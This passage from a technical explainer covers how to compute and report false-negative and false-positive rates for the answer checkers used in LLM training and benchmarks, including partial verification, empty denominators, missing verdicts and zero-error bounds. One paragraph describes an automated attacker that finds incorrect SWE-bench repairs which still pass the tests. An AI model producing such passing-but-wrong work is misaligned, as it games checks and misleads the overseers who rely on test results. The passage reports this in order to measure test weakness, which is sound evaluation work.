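To calculate the FNR, Xu and colleagues would have needed the number of correct responses that Prime Verifier accepted. They don't report how many responses it accepted, and they didn't label any of them. The design of the study gives only a ceiling. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million, and subtracting the 226,000 audited rejections leaves about 774,000. If Prime Verifier accepted all of those, and all were correct, its FNR would be:

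87,000 / (87,000 + 774,000) ≈ 10%

That is roughly the smallest value compatible with the published counts. The ceiling on acceptances includes responses without a boxed answer, so the actual number was probably lower and the FNR higher. There is no comparable estimate for the FPR, because the audit found about 139,000 wrong responses that the checker rejected but has no data on those it accepted.

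Statisticians who evaluate medical tests call this problem partial verification. A doctor may send a patient for a biopsy only if a screening test is positive, so researchers mostly learn the true condition of people who tested positive. If they calculate the test's sensitivity from the biopsied patients alone, the result is too high, because most of the people whose disease the test missed never had a biopsy. Xu and colleagues' study does the opposite and labels only responses that the verifier rejected. Calculated from those responses alone, Prime Verifier's FNR would be 100% and its FPR would be 0%, whatever its error rates on all responses.

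Begg and Greenes (1983), in *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias*, worked out how to correct for partial verification. Their method estimates the share of correct cases separately within each test result and then weights the two estimates by how common each result is. For an answer checker, it gives:

FNR = r × FOR / [r × FOR + (1 − r) × (1 − FDR)]

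Here r is the share of all outputs that the checker rejects, FOR is the false omission rate and FDR is the false discovery rate. In the 1,000-output example, r is 27.6%, FOR is 29.0% and FDR is 0.55%, so the FNR is 10%. Xu and colleagues measured only one of these three inputs.

Suppose an auditor of the same 1,000 outputs labels all 276 rejections and none of the 724 acceptances. The auditor finds 80 false negatives and 196 true negatives. Depending on how many of the accepted outputs are correct, the FNR could be from 10% to 100%, and the FPR from 0% to 79%. If the auditor then labels a random 100 of the acceptances and finds one wrong output, the best estimate is about 7 false positives among all 724. The estimated FNR is then 10.0% and the estimated FPR is 3.6%.

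That small sample is enough to estimate the FNR. If it had contained zero or two wrong outputs, the FNR estimate would have stayed between 9.9% and 10.2%, but the FPR estimate would have been 0% or 6.9%, respectively, because it depends on a handful of rare errors. An auditor who cares about false positives has to label many more accepted outputs.

The correction works only if, within each verdict, the outputs chosen for labelling resemble the ones left out, at least after the auditor accounts for recorded features such as the answer's format. Random sampling meets this condition, but picking out suspicious cases usually doesn't. Weighting can't help if the auditor labelled no outputs from one of the two verdicts, as in Xu and colleagues' audit.

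Cai and colleagues use a version of this calculation during training. They send a random 10% of the responses that a rule-based checker has rejected to TinyV, a small language model that Xu and colleagues trained to catch false negatives. They multiply the number of rejections that TinyV overturns by ten to estimate the total number of false negatives, then divide that estimate by the sum of the estimate and the number of responses the rule-based checker accepted. They count the accepted responses but don't label them, because they assume the rule-based checker almost never accepts a wrong one. In the 1,000-output example, TinyV would check 28 rejections and overturn about 8, so the estimated FNR would be 80/(80 + 724), or just under 10%.

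The estimate depends on the accuracy of TinyV's judgements, and the assumption about false positives would be badly wrong for a checker that accepts too many wrong answers. But the estimate does have the right denominator for an FNR, unlike the 38% in the same paper's figure caption. Cai and colleagues also report that appeals succeeded 22.9% of the time in one training run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 27.5% in another. Those figures estimate the false omission rate, which has rejected responses in the denominator, so they shouldn't be used as the FNR either.

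DeepMind's paper on AlphaCode, a system for solving programming-competition problems, is a case of the opposite selection. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reported that better tests had reduced the "false positive rate" of its dataset, CodeContests, from 62% to 4%. To measure this rate, the researchers took 50 problems that one of their models had solved according to the tests, and checked one accepted program for each by hand. The figures are false discovery rates, averaged over problems, because they give the share of accepted programs that were wrong, 31 of 50 and 2 of 50.

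The original tests could have a false discovery rate of 62% and still reject nearly all wrong programs, because the model had written a million programs for each problem and, on hard problems, nearly all of them were wrong. Suppose 10 of the million were correct and the tests accepted one wrong program in every 60,000. They would accept about 17 wrong programs along with the 10 correct ones, for a false discovery rate of about 62% and an FPR below 0.002%.

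Extra tests may not account for all of the improvement, because the team also removed problems whose tests still covered too little. The two sets of 50 programs therefore came from different collections of problems. The 4% excludes programs that gave the right results but exceeded the competition's time limits. If those count as errors, 23 of the 50 accepted programs, or 46%, were faulty even with the improved tests.

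### Two checkers on 500 problems

Sometimes a paper doesn't report the right rates, but its published counts still limit what they can be. In an appendix, Cai and colleagues count the errors two checkers made on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the 500 problems in MATH-500. A rule-based checker made 52 false negatives and no false positives. A language-model judge made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. Cai and colleagues divide all four counts by 500 and call the results "marginal rates".

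These are the 10.4%, 16.2% and 33.6% that Gupta and Joshi repeat in their survey. Earlier, they define the false-positive rate as a share of wrong outputs and the false-negative rate as a share of correct ones, but they don't mention that these figures have a different denominator. A reader would naturally take 33.6% for the judge's FPR, but it is the number of wrong answers the judge accepted divided by the number of all answers.

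The FPR has to be higher, because some of the 500 answers were correct. At least 81 were, since the judge rejected that many correct ones. That leaves at most 419 wrong answers, and the judge accepted 168 of them:

FPR ≥ 168 / 419 ≈ 40%

The same reasoning, again using only the judge's own counts, gives a minimum for the judge's FNR. At least 168 answers were wrong, so at most 332 were correct, and the FNR is at least 81/332, or 24.4%.

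The rule-based checker made no false positives, so its counts put a looser upper limit on the number of correct answers than the judge's do. Its 52 false negatives alone imply only that its FNR is at least 52/500, or 10.4%. If it graded the same 500 answers as the judge, however, the judge's 168 false positives mean that at most 332 of them were correct, which raises the bound to 52/332, or 15.7%.

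| | Rule-based checker | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives as a share of all 500 | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| Lowest possible FNR | 15.7% if both graded the same answers, otherwise 10.4% | 24.4% |
| False positives as a share of all 500 | 0% | 33.6% |
| Lowest possible FPR | 0% | 40.1% |

Cai and colleagues never state that both checkers graded the same answers, but one of their examples suggests it. Asked to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to −100, the model copied the sum out wrongly and then printed a long string of empty boxes. The record for that response shows that the rule-based checker rejected it and the judge accepted it. Even if the checkers graded different samples, the bound would be roughly right as long as the same model had produced both samples from the same problems, because the share of correct answers would be similar.

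That share can be estimated roughly from the untrained model's score on MATH-500, which Cai and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper as 52.0%. If a similar rule-based checker produced that score, it accepted about 260 of the 500 answers. Adding the 52 correct answers it rejected makes 312 correct and 188 wrong. The rule-based checker's FNR would then be about 17%, the judge's FNR about 26% and the judge's FPR about 89%. The 52.0% is an average over repeated samples, so the score on these 500 answers may differ, and the FPR estimate is sensitive to it. If 260 of the answers were correct instead of 312, the judge's FPR would be 70%.

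The judge's counts also support a conclusion that doesn't depend on the base rate. It was wrong on 249 of the 500 answers. If W is the number of wrong answers, its two error rates add up to:

168 / W + 81 / (500 − W)

The two rates add up to at least 96.5%, with the minimum when W is about 295. A checker that accepted answers at random would have rates adding up to 100%, so on these answers the judge did hardly better than chance. This is hard to see from the published figures of 33.6% and 16.2%, which look poor but usable.

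Cai and colleagues' training results suggest the same conclusion, if they used the same judge. Across six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 25.2% before training, 41.1% after training with rewards from the rule-based checker, and 29.6% after training with rewards from a language-model judge.

### Counting problems instead of outputs

Several responses often answer the same problem, so researchers have to decide whether to count responses or problems. Xu and colleagues count both. The 226,000 rejected responses came from 95,000 different problems, and 40,000 of those problems, or 42.1%, had at least one false negative. This figure doesn't confirm the 38.5%, which is a share of responses rather than problems, and the two needn't be close.

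The false negatives are clustered. Each of the 95,000 problems had between one and four rejected responses, with an average of 2.4, and 38.5% of the rejected responses were false negatives. If these had been spread at random, between 60% and 68% of the problems would have had at least one, depending on how the rejections were distributed. Only 42.1% did, and those problems had an average of 2.2 each. This makes sense if the cause is often the reference answer. When the reference answer is a whole sentence, the checker will probably reject every correct response to that problem.

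Clustering also reduces what an audit can learn from repeated answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight responses to the same question, though some of it may come from the questions' difficulty. By the usual formula for clustered samples, eight responses with that correlation give only about as much information as 1.7 independent ones:

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

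An audit of 8,000 responses to 1,000 questions is therefore much smaller than it looks.

The share of affected problems rises with the number of attempts. Xu and colleagues also trained two models on 5,000 difficult questions, with eight responses per question in each of 12 passes through the set. By the end, 46.7% of the questions for one model and 50.5% for the other had produced at least one false negative. Xu and colleagues suggest that the share rose because the models explored a wider range of answer formats. That may have happened, but a cumulative share can't fall, so the rise doesn't show that the checker's errors became more frequent. If Prime Verifier had made independent errors at a constant rate of 1% of responses, about 62% of the questions would have had at least one error after 96 responses.

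Attackers can raise a per-problem figure in the same way. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated attacker looked for repairs that were known to be incorrect but still passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt per task and on 28.5% when it could keep trying, although the tests were identical. These figures estimate how many tasks have a gap in their tests that a model could find through persistent searching. Neither is an FPR, because the denominator is tasks and the attacker was searching for repairs that would pass.

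### Audits of a chosen subset

Auditing is laborious, so researchers often concentrate on the cases where they expect to find errors. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting percentage applies only to the cases they chose. Xu and colleagues' benchmark, HardVerify-Math, is an extreme example. Prime Verifier had rejected at least one correct answer to each of its 250 questions, so the share of questions with a false negative is 100% by design. The benchmark can help developers compare checkers on hard formats, but it doesn't measure how often Prime Verifier fails on ordinary questions.

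OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found faults in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently. This figure can be misread as the rate for the whole benchmark. Unfair tests are one reason models fail, so the sample probably had a higher share of faulty tasks than the rest of the benchmark.

Dividing by all 500 tasks gives a figure for the whole benchmark:

82 / 500 = 16.4%

This is a minimum, because it treats the 362 unaudited tasks as faultless. The true share of tasks with overly strict tests may not be much higher, since o3 passed the unaudited tasks consistently and would usually have failed if the tests required something the description didn't mention. Some of these tasks could still have overly strict tests, because OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. A model that has memorized the original repair can use an unmentioned function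 name that a model without that exposure couldn't guess.

The 16.4% is a poor guide to how common overly weak tests are. A weak test makes a task easier to pass, so tasks with weak tests are more likely to be among the 362 that the auditors left out. Auditing only tasks that a model failed, like labelling only rejected outputs, reveals mistaken rejections but misses mistaken acceptances. The attacker's 28.5% suggests that weak tests are common in this benchmark, although that study sampled its tasks differently and the two percentages can't simply be added.

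Even as a minimum, 16.4% is large compared with the share of tasks left to solve. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, which means it failed about 95 tasks, and the audit found 82 faulty ones. Some of the 82 may be among the tasks the model passed, so the overlap is uncertain. But it was no longer safe to assume that most of the remaining failures were due to the model's errors.

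## Empty denominators and missing verdicts

If a model answers every question in a test set correctly, there are no wrong outputs, so the checker's false-positive rate (FPR) on that set is 0/0, which is undefined. An error rate is also undefined if the checker crashes on every case that would have counted towards its denominator. If a program prints 0% for an undefined FPR, the result looks the same as that of a checker that correctly rejected thousands of wrong answers.

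### How 0/0 arises

Empty denominators are common once an auditor divides the outputs into categories. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly and its mistakes fall at random. The chance that a category of 30 outputs contains no wrong ones is:

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

In an audit with 20 such categories, about four would have no false-positive rate. If the model answered 99% of questions correctly, about 15 categories would lack one.

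A category may contain only correct answers or only incorrect ones by design. The 2,062 unreduced fractions in Xin's audit are all rewrites of correct answers, so they can be used to calculate a false-negative rate (FNR) but not a false-positive rate (FPR). The false discovery rate is undefined if the checker accepts nothing, and the false omission rate is undefined if it rejects nothing.

A false-positive rate of 0/200 is evidence that the checker's true rate is below 10%, because a checker that accepted 10% of wrong outputs would almost certainly have accepted at least one of the 200. A rate of 0/0 is compatible with any true rate from 0% to 100%. It also has no natural default value, because the rate doesn't approach a single value as the number of wrong outputs shrinks to zero. However few there are, the rate is 0% if the checker accepts none of them and 100% if it accepts them all.

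### Averaging over categories

Suppose an audit finds an FPR of 10% for algebra and 10% for geometry, but the FPR for sets is undefined because the model made no mistakes on those questions. The average over the three categories depends on how the auditor treats the undefined rate.

| Treatment of the empty category | Calculation | Average FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute 0 | (10% + 10% + 0%) / 3 | 6.7% |
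| Substitute 1 | (10% + 10% + 100%) / 3 | 40% |
| Substitute one half | (10% + 10% + 50%) / 3 | 23.3% |
| Drop the category | (10% + 10%) / 2 | 10% |
| Report N/A | none | N/A for all three, 10% for the two measured |

Substituting 0 for the missing rate makes the checker look better than the evidence supports, and 1 makes it look worse, but the two results do bound the three-category average between 6.7% and 40% if the two measured rates are right. Dropping the category gives a plausible 10%, but this amounts to assuming that the checker does as well on sets as it does on average in the other two categories. It is safest to print N/A with the counts and say that the 10% covers two of the three categories.

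Dropping categories is riskier when comparing checkers. If every checker returns all its verdicts, the same categories drop out for all of them, because the labels determine which categories have no FPR. But a category can also be empty because one checker crashed on all of it. Dropping it then removes that checker's hardest cases from its average but leaves them in the other checkers' averages.

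### Averaging the rates or pooling the counts

An auditor can avoid averaging by dividing the total number of false positives across all categories by the total number of wrong outputs. An empty category adds nothing to either total, so this pooled rate is defined unless every category is empty.

Pooling and averaging can give very different answers. Xin changed whole-number reference answers by one and gave the results to four checkers, including a cascade that compares text, then numbers, then algebra. The cascade returned a verdict on 1,287 of these wrong answers, which Xin grouped by the size of the reference answer:

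| Size of reference answer | Wrong answers | Accepted | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 to 99 | 134 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 to 999 | 560 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 367 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 131 | 131 | 100% |
| 100,000 or more | 75 | 75 | 100% |

The pooled FPR is 206/1,287, or 16.0%, and the average of the six rates is 33.3%. Pooling weights every wrong answer equally, so the 560 three-digit answers count most, while averaging weights every size group equally. The table is more informative than either figure because it shows that the cascade's errors depend entirely on the size of the number.

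Pooling can also hide empty groups. If the dataset had contained no answers of 10,000 or more, the pooled FPR would have been 0/1,081, and readers could not have told from that figure that two groups were empty. A pooled rate should therefore be reported with a list of the groups that contributed no cases.

*Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (Forman and Scholz, 2010) examines the F-measure in cross-validation. In cross-validation, researchers divide a dataset into equal parts called folds and test a classifier on each fold after training it on the others. The F-measure combines precision P and recall R into one score, 2PR/(P + R). In one example, a text classifier searched for articles on a rare topic, with four such articles in each of four folds. It found 2, 0, 4 and 4 of them and made no false positives. In the fold where it found none, it had made no positive predictions,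 so its precision was 0/0.

Setting that fold's F-measure to zero gives an average of 67%, and skipping the fold gives 89%. Pooling the counts from all four folds gives 77%. Forman and Scholz then simulated a million rounds of ten-fold cross-validation for a classifier whose true F-measure was 80%. When positive cases were rare, substituting zero made the average estimate too low, and skipping folds made it too high. Pooling, which they recommend, was almost unbiased.

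Forman and Scholz's recommendation to pool counts across folds applies only partly to categories of answers. Folds are arbitrary pieces of one dataset, so they all estimate the same quantity, and differences in their size or difficulty are accidental. Algebra and set notation are different tasks, and a checker may be worse at one of them. Pooling is right for estimating the overall error rate on a mix of tasks like the test set's, but the separate rates are still needed. Forman and Scholz also defend zero as the correct value of an undefined F-measure, because the F-measure approaches zero near the undefined points. The FPR approaches no single value near its undefined points, so that argument doesn't apply to it.

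### What the software does by default

Often the choice is built into the software and the auditor doesn't notice it. Forman and Scholz found that one interface to WEKA 3.6.1, a machine-learning package, calculated the F-measure from pooled counts, while another averaged it over the folds.

The Python library scikit-learn lets users choose what its function returns for precision when there are no positive predictions and for recall when there are no positive labels. According to the library's *sklearn.metrics.precision recall fscore support* page, users can set `zero_division` to 0, 1, `nan` ("not a number") or the default, `"warn"`, which returns 0 and raises a warning. The function excludes undefined values set to `nan` from its averages. Not all of the library's metrics have had this setting, and a task list on scikit-learn's GitHub site includes adding it to the accuracy score for completely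 empty input.

By default, the R package yardstick instead removes undefined classes from the average and prints a warning, as its test output on tidymodels' *class precision* page shows. Suppose a grader can mark answers correct, partly correct or wrong, but never uses "partly correct", and its precision is 90% for each of the other two marks. The default average is 60% in scikit-learn and 90% in yardstick.

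The same default of 0 can raise or lower the average FPR, depending on how a programmer calculates it. One way to get an FPR from scikit-learn is to treat "wrong" as the positive class, calculate its recall, which is the share of wrong outputs the checker rejects, and subtract that from 1. For a category with no wrong outputs, recall defaults to 0, so the FPR is 100%. In the example with algebra, geometry and sets, the average would be 40%. A programmer who divides the counts directly and returns 0 whenever the denominator is 0 would get an average of 6.7% from the same data.

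### Pseudo-counts

Another way to avoid dividing by zero is to add small invented counts, called pseudo-counts, to the real ones. Cai and colleagues do this when they estimate a rule-based checker's FNR during training by having TinyV recheck a sample of its rejections. If F is the estimated number of false negatives and A is the number of responses that the rule-based checker accepted, then:

estimated FNR = (F + α) / (F + A + α + β)

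Cai and colleagues set both α and β to 0.00001. This is like having seen a hundred-thousandth of a false negative and a hundred-thousandth of a true positive before the data arrived. If the rule-based checker accepts nothing and TinyV overturns nothing, F and A are both 0, and the estimate is:

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.00001) = 1/2

Any two equal pseudo-counts turn 0/0 into one half, whatever their size, so the value comes entirely from the choice to make them equal. With pseudo-counts this small, a single observation almost completely determines the estimate. One accepted response and no overturned rejections would lower it from 50% to about 0.001%, while one overturned rejection and no accepted responses would raise it to almost 100%.

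This probably does little harm in Cai and colleagues' training runs. Each step has 128 questions and eight responses to each, so the checker will rarely accept none of them. Cai and colleagues also smooth the estimate by adding 10% of the new value to 90% of the previous average. If that average were 10%, a step with 0/0 would raise it to 14%, although the step contained no information about the FNR. A program could avoid this increase by leaving the average unchanged when F and A are both 0.

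Besides preventing division by zero, larger pseudo-counts can stop small categories from producing extreme estimates. If α and β are both 1, a checker with no errors on eight cases gets a rate of 1/10 instead of 0/8. This rate mixes the data with an assumption, so readers need the original counts and the pseudo-counts to separate the two. When a category has no cases, the estimate comes entirely from the assumption, and N/A is better in a published table.

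### When the checker returns no verdict

A checker may crash, run out of time or fail to parse an answer. If it crashes on all 200 wrong outputs in a test set, it accepts none of them, so a program that divides false positives by all wrong outputs reports a false-positive rate of 0/200, or 0%. A checker that correctly rejected all 200 would get the same rate.

Xin avoids this by running each check in a separate process with a five-second limit and recording crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. This makes it possible to calculate coverage, the share of cases on which the checker returned any verdict:

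coverage = (accepted + rejected) / (accepted + rejected + no verdict)

When some inputs receive no verdict, the denominator of an error rate can be either all inputs with the relevant label or only the evaluated inputs, those that received a verdict. For the checker that crashes on all 200 wrong outputs, the FPR is 0/200 on all inputs and 0/0 on evaluated inputs. Xin reports N/A whenever coverage is zero.

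The choice of denominator matters most for the cascade. It returned verdicts on 27,299 of the 31,266 rewrites that were equivalent to the reference answer and accepted all of those, so its acceptance rate was 87.3% over all the rewrites and 100% over those it judged. Parse failures caused all 3,967 missing verdicts. The rewrites without verdicts included all 2,062 unreduced fractions and all 634 rewrites of sets, so Xin gives the cascade's false-negative rate as N/A in both categories. Reporting 0% would have implied that the cascade handled those forms perfectly.

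The cascade's 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because the 27,299 rewrites it could parse were also easy for a simple string matcher. The two checkers disagreed on only 0.4% of these rewrites, and the cascade accepted them all, so the string matcher must have accepted 99.6%, compared with 87.0% of all 31,266. However, the LaTeX configuration of Math-Verify accepted 78.0% of the 27,299, slightly less than its 79.9% on the full set.

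Coverage, like an error rate, depends on which cases are counted. The cascade's 87.3% coverage leaves out the inputs that Xin excluded from the error counts, such as boxed answers. The cascade returned no verdict on any of the 19,952 boxed answers or the 326 answers in scientific notation, and including them would reduce its coverage to about 53%. Averaging over checkers can also hide where verdicts are missing. Coverage for all four checkers together was 96.5%, but all the missing verdicts came from the cascade, since the other three returned a verdict on every rewrite they were meant to handle.

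### Missing verdicts in a three-by-two table

Medical researchers have the same problem with scans that are too blurred to read. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*, studied research on coronary CT angiography, a scan used to find narrowed heart arteries. They added a third row to the usual table of positive and negative results, for scans that couldn't be evaluated. Their "intention to diagnose" approach keeps these patients in the calculation and counts each unreadable scan as a false negative if the patient has the disease and a false positive if not. A later meta-analysis, *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, describes this rule as a "worst case scenario".

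The treatment of missing verdicts can affect an answer checker's measured error rates. Suppose the software behind the earlier table of 1,000 outputs recorded every crash as a rejection, and that crashes accounted for 30 of the 80 rejected correct outputs and 50 of the 196 rejected wrong outputs.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | No verdict | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled correct** | 720 | 50 | 30 | 800 | 96.3% |
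| **Labelled wrong** | 4 | 146 | 50 | 200 | 75.0% |

Overall coverage is 92%, which conceals that the checker failed on a quarter of the wrong outputs. The same counts give four pairs of error rates:

| Treatment of missing verdicts | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 50/770 = 6.5% | 4/150 = 2.7% |
| Count them as rejections | 80/800 = 10.0% | 4/200 = 2.0% |
| Count them as acceptances | 50/800 = 6.3% | 54/200 = 27.0% |
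| Count them as errors (intention to diagnose) | 80/800 = 10.0% | 54/200 = 27.0% |

If the checker judged every output and its existing verdicts stayed the same, its FPR on these outputs would be between 2% and 27%. The missing verdicts alone create this uncertainty, and a larger test set with the same coverage wouldn't remove it.

In the heart-scan studies, keeping the unreadable scans in the table made the test look worse. The positive likelihood ratio, which compares how often diseased and healthy patients test positive, fell from 9.1 to 4.4. Schuetz and colleagues reported this in a conference abstract, *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach*, and concluded that including the unreadable scans gives a more realistic picture of a test's clinical value.

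Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, disagreed. When they reanalysed the 26 studies, leaving out unreadable scans gave a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 87.4%, compared with 91.7% and 76.2% under intention to diagnose, which counts unreadable scans as errors. They argued that the lower figures could be misleading. If the chance of an unreadable scan depends only on whether the patient has the disease, and not on what the scan would have shown, the readable scans are a fair sample within each group. Leaving out the unreadable scans then causes no bias, but counting them as errors makes the test look less accurate than it is. In simulations with 10% of results missing, intention to diagnose underestimated both sensitivity and specificity by about 12% of their true values.

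Those simulations all assumed that failures were unrelated to what the result would have been, so they don't show which approach is better when that assumption is false. The assumption is often doubtful for answer checkers. A timeout on an overloaded server may have nothing to do with the answer, but a parse failure is usually caused by the answer's form. If a checker can parse some answers of each form, an auditor can estimate its error rate for each form separately and weight the results. The cascade returned no verdicts on unreduced fractions or sets, so an auditor can't use its verdicts on other forms to estimate its errors on those two.

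### When a missing verdict counts as a rejection

Schuetz and colleagues and Ma and colleagues are partly answering different questions. Ma and colleagues wanted to know how accurate the test is when it works, whereas the intention-to-diagnose approach of Schuetz and colleagues also counts the cases where it fails. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, argue that no single way of handling inconclusive results is best and that the analysis should follow how doctors will use the test.

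Shinkins and colleagues give the example of a CT scan for bladder cancer that was inconclusive for 15% of patients. When they left these patients out, specificity was 100%, and 99% of positive results were correct. But missing a cancer is dangerous, so doctors would send patients with inconclusive scans for further examination, as they would after a positive scan. When inconclusive scans were counted as positive, specificity fell to 83%, and only 58% of positive results were correct.

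In training, a missing verdict usually has the same effect as a rejection, because the model gets no reward. A crash on a correct output therefore counts as a false negative, while a crash on a wrong output does no immediate harm. For the checker in the example, the relevant FNR is 10% and the relevant FPR is 2%. The same reasoning applies to a benchmark that gives no credit for unjudged answers.

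Other uses require treating missing verdicts differently. If the training software discards unjudged outputs, the rates on evaluated inputs describe the rewards the model receives. If a teacher marks by hand whatever the automatic grader can't process, a crash makes more work for the teacher but doesn't give the student a wrong mark. If a second checker takes over after a crash, the auditor should measure the final verdict of the two checkers together. A programmer who plans to fix the crashes shouldn't rely on the 2%, because the repaired checker might accept some of the 50 wrong outputs that now make it crash.

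Readers can recalculate the rates for their own purposes if they have the counts. Shinkins and colleagues found that only 400 of 1,156 diagnostic studies (35%) explicitly reported inconclusive and missing results. They warn that adding a figure like coverage isn't enough, because readers may still look only at the familiar accuracy figures. Printing the number of missing verdicts next to each error rate makes the missing verdicts harder to overlook.

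The following function returns the counts along with the rate on evaluated inputs:

```
function error_rate(cases, label, error_verdict):
    errors = 0
    judged = 0
    missing = 0
    for each case in cases with case.label == label:
        if case.verdict is neither ACCEPT nor REJECT:
            missing = missing + 1
        else:
            judged = judged + 1
            if case.verdict == error_verdict:
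                errors = errors + 1
    if judged == 0:
        rate = "N/A"
    else:
        rate = errors / judged
    return errors, judged, missing, rate
```

Calling the function with WRONG and ACCEPT gives the FPR, and calling it with CORRECT and REJECT gives the FNR. For the 1,000 outputs, it returns (4, 150, 50, 2.7%) for the FPR and (50, 770, 30, 6.5%) for the FNR. Counting missing verdicts as rejections adds `missing` to the denominator of both rates and to the numerator of the FNR. The counts also show why a rate is N/A. For the FNR of Xin's cascade on sets, the function would return (0, 0, 634, N/A), because the cascade failed on every case. For a category with no correct outputs, it would return (0, 0, 0, N/A).

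## What zero observed errors shows

If a checker accepts none of 300 wrong answers, its measured false-positive rate (FPR) is 0/300, or 0%. Unlike 0/0, this is evidence about the checker, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. A checker that accepts one wrong answer in 1,000 would get the same result about three times in four. The result does support an upper bound, the highest true rate compatible with seeing no errors at a stated confidence level.

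### The rule of three

Let p be the true FPR. The checker rejects any one wrong answer with probability 1 − p, so it rejects n independent wrong answers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely it becomes that the checker gets through all n without an error. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* simplifies the first equation by taking natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

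| Wrong answers, none accepted | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths in a series of operations, and advised using it when n is above 30. They took it from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Medical journals had discussed the rule as early as 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

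The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate is above the bound, the auditor has seen a result that happens less than 5% of the time at that rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on language-model judges, uses the same argument to prove a bound for any number of errors. This bound is the largest rate at which there is still at least a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer. For example, one false positive among 300 wrong answers raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%.

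An upper bound is the highest error rate that the data can't rule out, not an estimate of the error rate. If a checker accepts 0 of 10 wrong answers, ten cases are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 25%, but the result doesn't suggest that the rate is that high. Drug regulators use the upper bound 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some of them look more common than they are.

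### Exact and Wilson bounds on 573 cases

In Xin's audit of mathematics checkers, one category, labelled "group", has 573 rewrites of reference answers and no false negatives for any of the four checkers. Three common methods give slightly different bounds on the false-negative rate (FNR) of each checker:

| Method | Calculation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided exact | 1 − 0.05^(1/573) | 0.52% |
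| Two-sided exact | 1 − 0.025^(1/573) | 0.64% |
| Two-sided Wilson | 1.96² / (573 + 1.96²) | 0.67% |

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no observed errors, the lower end is 0%, which can't be too high, so the upper end is a 97.5% bound. The Wilson interval contains every rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p. When the observed rate is zero, the upper end satisfies p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and solving for p gives the formula in the table. Xin reports the Wilson interval, rounded to 0.0–0.7%.

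Any of the three is acceptable if the auditor names it, but the most familiar formula for a standard error fails when no errors are observed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error of an average score s as √(s(1 − s)/n) when each answer scores 0 or 1. If s is an error rate of zero, the standard error is also zero whatever the value of n, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) criticises intervals of this type after simulating 80,000 small evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each. At the smallest sizes, only Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true value about as often as they should have.

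If a table reports error rates without bounds, very different results can look the same. In Xin's results for whole-number answers changed by one, the groups with 20 and 560 wrong answers both appear as 0.0, but the one-sided exact upper bound is 13.9% for the group of 20 and 0.53% for the group of 560.

### Which cases count towards n

Only a case that could have produced the error counts towards n. For false positives, that means a wrong output on which the checker returned a verdict. The rule-based checker made no false positives on 500 MATH-500 answers. By the rough estimate given earlier, about 188 of those answers were wrong, so the bound on the FPR is 1.6%. Using all 500 answers gives 3/500, or 0.6%, which is a bound on false positives as a share of all outputs. If the model had answered 490 questions correctly, leaving 10 wrong answers, observing no false positives would give an FPR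 bound of 25.9%.

The distinction can be harmless in medicine. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a new blood test for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps 1 in 250,000 newborns. The test had given 13,000 negative results and no positive ones. The n in the formula should include only babies without the disorder, but the expected number with it among 13,000 newborns is only about 0.05, so using the full 13,000 hardly changes the bound. The distinction matters more for benchmark outputs, because most of them may be correct.

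### The Bayesian alternative

A 95% confidence bound of 1% does not mean that the FPR has a 95% probability of being below 1%. To make that kind of statement, an auditor needs a prior, a probability distribution describing what the auditor believed about the rate before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the results to give an updated distribution, the posterior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses beta distributions, with parameters a and b. The prior has the same effect as having already seen a errors in a + b cases, so a and b are pseudo-counts of the kind described earlier. After n more cases without an error, the posterior mean is a/(a + b + n).

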